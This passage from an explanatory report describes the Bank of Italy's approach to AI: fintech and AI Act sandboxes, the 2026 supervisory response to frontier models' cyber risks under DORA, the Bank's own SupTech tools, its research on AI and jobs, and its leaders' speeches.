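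| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised test with real customers, for up to 18 months, with temporary relief from some financial rules | A permanent licence |

Milano Hub devoted its first call for proposals to AI. The sandbox rests on a 2019 law and also involves CONSOB and IVASS.

A hypothetical start-up might build a model that reads a shopkeeper's bank transactions, predicts when cash will run short and offers a small loan a week earlier. The founders might first use Canale Fintech to ask whether they need a lending licence. They may not need one if they are only selling the software to banks. Milano Hub could then help them work out how to explain the forecasts and test them for bias. They would need the sandbox only if they wanted to try the service on real shopkeepers and a financial rule prevented it.

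None of this would settle their position under the AI Act, because scoring a sole trader is a high-risk use. The Act requires a separate kind of sandbox for AI systems, and the draft decree, the *Schema di decreto legislativo*, puts AgID and ACN in charge of the Italian one. This sandbox is open to companies that provide AI systems or plan to, with priority for small firms and start-ups. A joint group from the two agencies selects the projects, approves their testing plans and checks progress through logs and audits.

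The draft's definitions list the FinTech sandbox separately from the AI sandbox and link the FinTech sandbox to the 2019 law. The Bank can take part in the AI sandbox in two ways. Representatives of other competent authorities may attend the joint group's meetings on projects in their field, so the Bank could attend meetings on the start-up's loan model. The Bank can also take part when the coordination committee, which sets the sandbox's priorities, discusses financial matters.

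A start-up could need both tests, because they offer different kinds of relief. The FinTech sandbox can temporarily relax financial rules. The AI Act protects a company from fines for breaching the Act during the test if it follows its testing plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for harm to others. Unless the authorities coordinate well, the start-up could waste effort running two trials, with two sets of paperwork, on the same shopkeepers.

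### The 2026 warning

In spring 2026 the Bank turned its attention from the AI that firms use to the AI that others could use against them. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in computer code, an ability useful both to people defending a system and to people trying to break into it.

On 29 May the Bank's governor, Fabio Panetta, said in his annual speech that the Bank was in touch with global AI providers before they released new models to the financial sector. Reuters' *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks* (2026) reported that the Bank had also begun discussions with national authorities, financial firms and the companies that run their computer systems. In a longer version of the story, Za writes that the contacts with companies such as Anthropic are meant to ensure that financial firms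 implement the new models properly once they are public.

Other authorities soon raised the same concern. On 18 June the Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali (2026), through which Italian authorities oversee the stability of the financial system, discussed how frontier models could make cyberattacks more likely in the short term. A few days later Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banche e AI, la Vigilanza frena la spinta dei fondi* (2026) reported that supervisors wanted banks to adopt AI prudently and test how well it worked, especially where it affected cybersecurity. On 25 June the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about frontier AI (*Segnalazione del Comitato europeo per il rischio sistemico*, 2026).

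The concern is clearest with software updates. When a software company publishes an update to fix a flaw, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find out what was wrong. Banks may need to test the update before installing it, because a faulty one could stop payments. This delay was tolerable when attackers needed weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. If a model can do it in hours, a bank that takes two weeks to test an update is exposed for nearly all of that time.

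The ECB acted first for the large banks it supervises directly. Euronews' *BCE ai grandi gruppi bancari europei* (2026) reported on 7 July that the ECB had told them to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the banks' chief executives and gave them four months to adapt their defences, according to La Repubblica's *Proteggere i conti dagli attacchi dell'IA*.

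The Bank of Italy followed on 17 July with its *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026) on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models. It invited the firms it supervises directly to take the measures needed to strengthen their risk management and the security of their computer systems. IVASS made the same request of insurers. As DB Formazione's *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a training course on the requests, describes it, each firm must:

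- assess how the most advanced AI affects its cybersecurity
- report on how exposed it is to the risks and whether its safeguards are adequate
- send the report by 31 December 2026

The request therefore also covers a payment firm that uses no AI at all.

### The basis in DORA

In its July communication, the Bank invited firms, without ordering them, to consider whether what they do under DORA is still enough when attackers have better tools. DORA, the EU regulation on how financial firms manage technology and cyber risk, is binding. Since 17 January 2025, it has required firms to protect their systems, report major incidents, test their defences and control their suppliers.

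DB Formazione's course covers the expectations of the Bank, IVASS, the ECB and the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, which issued a joint statement on 31 July. Its programme is a good guide to the work firms face, though it does not separate one authority's requests from another's. Most of the subjects are based directly on DORA.

| Subject in the course | Existing duty under DORA | Why advanced AI makes it more pressing |
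|---|---|---|
| List of systems | Identify and classify systems and the functions they support | A forgotten server is easier for attackers to find |
| Software updates | Have a documented policy for installing them | Attackers need less time to exploit a known flaw |
| Testing | Test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year | Realistic attack scenarios become more complex |
| Suppliers | Assess them before signing and keep a register of contracts | One flaw in shared software can expose many firms |
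| Board | Take final responsibility for technology risk | The board may have to revise how much risk it accepts |

The course also covers using AI for defence, such as scanning a firm's own software for weaknesses and monitoring network traffic for signs of an intruder. The supervisors' concern about attackers using AI is therefore also a reason for firms to use more of it, although a small bank may struggle to find people who can act on the results.

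The Bank had used a similar method before. In its *Comunicazione al mercato in materia di sicurezza ICT* (2024), published on 23 December, just before DORA began to apply, it drew firms' attention to the security of their systems. Firms were to compare themselves with DORA's requirements and assess how they managed technology risk. The following February the Bank supplied a standard form with its *Istruzioni operative relative alle valutazioni previste dalla Comunicazione al mercato* (2025), partly so that it could compare the answers.

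On 9 October 2026, about halfway between the July request and the deadline, the Bank held a seminar in Rome on the challenges and prospects of advanced AI for digital resilience. The Bank's notice of the event is titled *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

The reports due in December will have the same weakness as the surveys, since firms will again be judging themselves. A small bank that rents nearly all its software may not know how quickly its supplier installs updates. The Bank can check this through on-site inspections of technology suppliers. The law firm Bird & Bird says the Bank has begun a programme of these inspections, including at some suppliers that do not count as critical, and that they are already having a significant effect on the suppliers and their clients.

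DORA requires a financial firm's contracts for critical or important functions to let supervisors inspect the supplier. The Bank may therefore be able to inspect the security of a company that sells loan-scoring software, while ACN decides whether the scoring model meets the AI Act.

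## The Bank's own use of AI, its research on jobs and its leaders' views

The Bank of Italy also uses AI in its own work, often with the same methods as the lenders it supervises. In October 2022 Magda Bianco, then head of the Bank's consumer protection department, opened the presentation of the credit-scoring study by Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues. She said the Bank's supervisory technology (SupTech) tools were still being tested. The Bank was developing some of them alone and others with its fellow euro-area supervisors. By April 2026 the OECD counted six of the Bank's tools in production.

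### Checking the figures that banks report

Banks and insurers send the Bank of Italy's statisticians large amounts of data, and errors in it can distort both supervision and monetary policy. *Applying artificial intelligence to support regulatory reporting management* (Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine machine-learning studies by the Bank's statistics staff. The Bank had put the methods from five into daily use and planned to introduce a sixth. The other three remained experiments, mainly because the Bank could not spare the staff to introduce them.

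One of the five tools checks how much each bank reports lending to companies and households, figures used in the euro area's monthly credit statistics. The older checks used fixed thresholds. A hypothetical rule that flagged any monthly change of more than 5% would raise a false alarm when a small bank made one large loan, and would miss a 3% error at a big bank whose lending rarely changes.

The newer tool uses many decision trees, like most of the lenders' scoring models, but it predicts a range instead of a single number. It then adjusts the range for the bank's "imprecision rate", which reflects the bank's whole history of errors and corrections. Suppose the trees predict that two banks will each report between 9.8 and 10.3 billion euros. The tool might narrow the range to between 9.9 and 10.2 billion for the bank that often corrects its figures. If both banks then report 10.25 billion,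 only the bank with the narrower range gets a query.

This tool found errors more accurately than the fixed thresholds and raised fewer false alarms, even for company loans, which are harder to predict. But a bank's old record still counts against it after it has repaired its reporting system. Benedetto and colleagues recognise that such comparisons can put unjustified pressure on some firms. A data manager therefore checks each result before the bank is contacted and, if the result seems right, sends a query with enough detail for the bank to find the cause.

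A second tool looks for false changes in insurers' portfolios. Every quarter insurers list their assets, each with a code that should stay the same. If an insurer mistypes the code of a government bond, the statistics show that it sold one bond and bought another. The tool pairs assets from one quarter with assets from the next and measures how much they differ in market value, maturity, description and other features. It compares descriptions by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. A random forest, another combination of decision trees, then estimates whether the two entries are the same asset. A person checks any pair that probably is the same asset but has different codes.

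In live use in 2022, about 60% of the cases the tool flagged were real anomalies. That is a decent rate for a list of cases to check, though it would be terrible for a system that fined insurers automatically. The percentage does not include errors the tool missed.

The shortest-lived of the five tools sorted notices from Borsa Italiana, the Italian stock exchange. The exchange published around 25,000 in 2020, and only about 4,000 contained anything useful for the Bank's securities database. A data manager had to look through more than 100 a day. The Bank trained a logistic regression model on the words on each notice's first page, and the model did better than the data managers. About two years later the exchange changed the format of its notices, which made the model less accurate. By then the exchange was also publishing more structured information, so the Bank replaced the model with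 fixed rules.

The planned sixth tool assesses banks' replies to data checks. When a check flags a figure, the bank may correct it or confirm it and explain why. The model predicts whether a data manager would accept the explanation, based on its text, the type of check and the reporting behaviour of the whole banking system. In tests it performed about as well as the data managers and sometimes better. But it was trained on their past decisions, so it could repeat their consistent mistakes, much as a credit model can repeat past discrimination.

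The other five studies were:

| Task | Status in April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assign companies to an economic sector | In use since 2021 | Several models were about equally accurate, so the Bank chose the simplest |
| Infer a corporate shareholder's country from its name | In use | About 98% accurate |
| Find errors in the number of debit cards issued | Experiment | Found errors that the existing checks had missed |
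| Compare data on individual company loans with banks' totals | Experiment | A combination of models beat each single model |
| Decide whether a bank's revised data on bad loans are good enough to release | Experiment | Same decision in 97% of cases as with full information |

The 98% score is a little less impressive than it looks, because the vast majority of the shareholders are Italian and a program that always answered "Italy" would also score well. Classifying foreign shareholders correctly is harder, and the model did so for most of the countries that invest heavily in Italy.

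### Tools for supervisors

The OECD describes tools for six areas of the Bank's work: inspections, boards of directors, the suitability of managers, ownership, customer complaints and the banking ombudsman. They are meant to help supervisors analyse information and set priorities, and people still make the decisions.

As an inspector drafts a finding, the inspection tool suggests improvements to the text, drawing on an up-to-date database of the applicable rules. Staff who check that findings are consistent across inspections also use it. This should help when two teams find the same weakness at two banks but one calls it serious and the other calls it minor.

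Another tool analyses how well a bank's board works by looking at how often members speak, what kind of contributions they make, how many topics they cover and how deeply they discuss them. A supervisor can reasonably worry about a board that approves every proposal without a question. But a director can ask many pointless questions, and boards may prolong discussions for the record if they know that the supervisor measures them. The results are therefore better used to decide which boards to examine than to grade them.

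In a suitability check, the Bank must decide whether a person is fit to help run a financial firm. The tool gathers information on the person from the credit register, the business register, the Bank's record of past penalties, and reports on large loans and related parties. It turns this information into warning signs for the analyst. A separate AI module searches press articles in the Factiva database for signs of damage to the person's reputation. The module could confuse two people with the same name, so the analyst has to read the articles.

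The ownership tool uses automated reasoning, which applies explicit logical rules to known facts instead of learning patterns from examples. Suppose a company called Alfa owns 25% of a bank and 60% of another company, Beta, which owns 30% of the same bank. Alfa controls Beta and so decides how Beta votes, which gives Alfa 55% of the votes and control of the bank, even though neither company owns a majority of the bank's shares. Alfa's economic stake is only 43%, which is its own 25% plus 60% of Beta's 30%. Real ownership chains can run through dozens of companies, and the tool can work through them much faster than an analyst with a spreadsheet. Staff can also check each step of its reasoning, which is difficult with a large collection of decision trees.

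### Complaints and disputes

The Bank received more than 12,800 complaints from customers about their banks and lenders in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to its *Rapporto sugli esposti dei clienti delle banche e delle finanziarie* (2026). Most of the rise came from complaints about current accounts, which grew by 28%. Many of these were from customers whose bank had blocked their account, often after checks for money laundering.

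The Bank developed a tool called EspTech to help with this volume. It groups complaints by meaning, so "my card has stopped working" and "I can't pay with my debit card" can go in the same group even though they share few words. If one group suddenly grows, staff can look for a common cause. In 2024, for example, complaints about blocked cards and payment services more than tripled because of computer problems at one banking group. The tool also helps staff spot complaints that fit no group, which may be the first sign of a new kind of fraud.

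EspTech could help the Bank supervise the AI that banks use. If complaints about blocked accounts jump after a bank installs a new model to detect money laundering, the model may be flagging too many legitimate customers. The complaints would give inspectors a good reason to ask the bank about the model, though they would not prove it was at fault, since customers rarely know why a bank has blocked their account.

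A related tool, AbefTech, groups the banking ombudsman's past decisions by similarity and helps its staff check whether cases are admissible and remove names from decisions before publication. CityWire's *Aumentano gli esposti a Bankitalia* (2025) reported that the project phase was complete and that decisions remained entirely with the ombudsman's panels. Cases took 114 days on average, against a legal limit of 180, but the tool can't have contributed much to that because it had only just left the project phase.

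The OECD is slightly inconsistent about both tools. It describes them as tested, but also says that the Bank uses EspTech to manage complaints, and it seems to count both among the six tools in production. It gives no accuracy figures for any of the six, so outsiders know much more about how well the Bank checks debit-card statistics than about how well its software identifies potentially unsuitable bank directors.

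### Rules for the Bank's own AI

The statistics department follows principles familiar to supervised banks. It tests a tool on a small task, compares the costs with the benefits and prefers a simple method when a complicated one does no better. People decide what to do with the output. The department also publishes technical papers on its methods so that banks and other researchers can examine them.

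The Bank has not solved the problem of explaining its models' alerts. More complex models can detect subtler errors, but they make it harder to tell a bank why its figure looks wrong. This matters because the Bank can demand a correction and, in some cases, an anomaly may lead to action for non-compliance. Benedetto and colleagues want a way to show a bank automatically which factor contributed most to an alert. Lenders have much the same difficulty explaining rejections to applicants.

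Benedetto and colleagues say the AI Act's requirements do not directly apply to these statistical tools, because the tools do not affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Bank keeps this under review. The argument is convincing for a tool that checks loan totals, but it is harder to apply to suitability checks, where someone could lose a board seat if an analyst fails to catch a false alarm.

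AbefTech is harder to classify. Point 8 of Annex III covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and similar uses in out-of-court disputes. The Act's recitals limit the out-of-court uses to procedures with legal effects for the parties, and exclude purely administrative help such as removing names. Since the ombudsman's decisions are not binding, AbefTech is probably not high-risk. If it were, the data protection authority would presumably supervise it.

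The Bank has an internal committee that coordinates some of its AI work across departments, and a research group of economists, statisticians and computer scientists. It also trains its own specialists, partly because it must hire through public competitions and compete with private firms for the best candidates. Some employees take a full master's degree in data science, and others attend a two-year internal academy.

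Central banks could save effort by building tools together, since they all check similar data. The ECB's Virtual Lab is an online platform where supervisors can work on shared projects and use generative AI. Benedetto and colleagues found that such initiatives had so far been better at exchanging information than at producing common tools. They want authorities to commit staff to a joint programme with a shared computer platform. The OECD likewise suggests that EU authorities consider sharing more of their SupTech.

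### AI and Italian jobs

The Bank's economists also study how AI may affect work in Italy. Research in this field usually starts from "occupational exposure", which measures how far the abilities needed in a job overlap with what AI can do. Exposure is high for an accounts clerk, for example, and low for a roofer. To calculate it, researchers list the abilities a job requires, such as understanding written text or lifting heavy objects, weight each by its importance to the job, and score how closely each relates to uses of AI such as translation or image recognition.

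A high exposure score can mean different things for different workers. A judge reads and writes all day and is therefore highly exposed, but few people would let a machine pass sentence. Researchers therefore add a second measure, complementarity, which takes account of factors such as how serious a mistake would be, how much the job depends on dealing with people face to face and how much training it needs. Among highly exposed workers, AI is more likely to assist those with high complementarity and more likely to replace some of the work of those with low complementarity.

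Exposure scores do not predict job losses, because they do not account for whether employers will buy the technology, whether cheaper services will attract more customers or what new tasks will appear. They also go out of date as AI improves.

In the Bank's own statistics department, for example, reading stock exchange notices is highly exposed to AI, and for a while a model did it better than people. But a single tool saves only part of someone's time. Benedetto and colleagues say that the savings become tangible only once an office has many such tools, and that the aim is to move staff to more valuable work. Private firms under pressure to cut costs may choose differently from the Bank.

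### What the Bank's leaders say

Bianco's 2022 speech was mostly about protecting customers. She said AI could bring credit to people without a conventional financial record, but could also create new kinds of exclusion through unintended discrimination. The financial sector had little experience with these methods, so she called for caution and constant dialogue between supervisors and firms. She also wanted financial regulators to work more closely with regulators outside finance, as the AI Act now requires.

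Fabio Panetta, governor since 2023, has spoken more about growth. In his annual address on 29 May 2026, he presented AI as a remedy for Italy's weak productivity, according to The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI*. In his 2 July speech, *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development* (2026), he said that AI had already entered production. *Managing the transition*, a published text of that speech, argues that Italy and Europe have the savings, research and expertise they need but too rarely combine them on a large enough scale. Panetta wanted AI to spread through the economy instead of staying at the technological frontier.

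The evidence for the productivity gains is still fairly limited, at least in Italian finance. The OECD survey relied on firms' own judgement of their gains. A bank that writes reports faster may not be more productive if it spends the time saved on unnecessary reports.

On 15 July, in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation* (2026), Panetta told the Italian Banking Association that two opposing forces were shaping the world economy. One was the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised energy prices. The other was AI, which was increasing investment, trade in high-tech goods and share prices. Higher share prices were in turn increasing household wealth and spending.

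He discussed the work of central banks in *La sfida dell'innovazione* (2026), a speech in Kyiv on 21 September. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Panetta*, he argued that AI can help central banks find patterns in large, unstructured datasets and so improve their forecasts. He also argued that AI is changing the economy they are trying to forecast, and that it affects demand and supply over very different periods.

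At first, AI investment could easily raise inflation more than productivity gains lower it. If companies spend heavily on data centres this year but become more productive only in five years, the spending pushes prices up now and the extra output holds them down later. A central bank that raises interest rates may discourage useful investment, but one that waits for productivity gains that never arrive will let inflation persist. Better software is of limited help, because models are trained on past data, which contain few comparable changes. Panetta concluded that a central bank's credibility now depends partly on understanding such changes and adapting to them, as well as on stable prices and independence.

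Gian Luca Trequattrini, the deputy director general, has stayed closer to Bianco's concerns, as in his November remarks on financial advice. His speech in Bari on 1 December 2026, *Competenze, pensiero critico e tutela della privacy nella finanza digitale* (2026), was about skills, critical thinking and privacy in digital finance.

These speeches differ partly because a governor talks about growth and inflation more than a head of consumer protection does. Bianco and Panetta agree that the authorities themselves have to learn to use AI well. But the OECD found that the Bank's inspections did not yet focus specifically on AI and covered it only as part of computer risk and credit risk.
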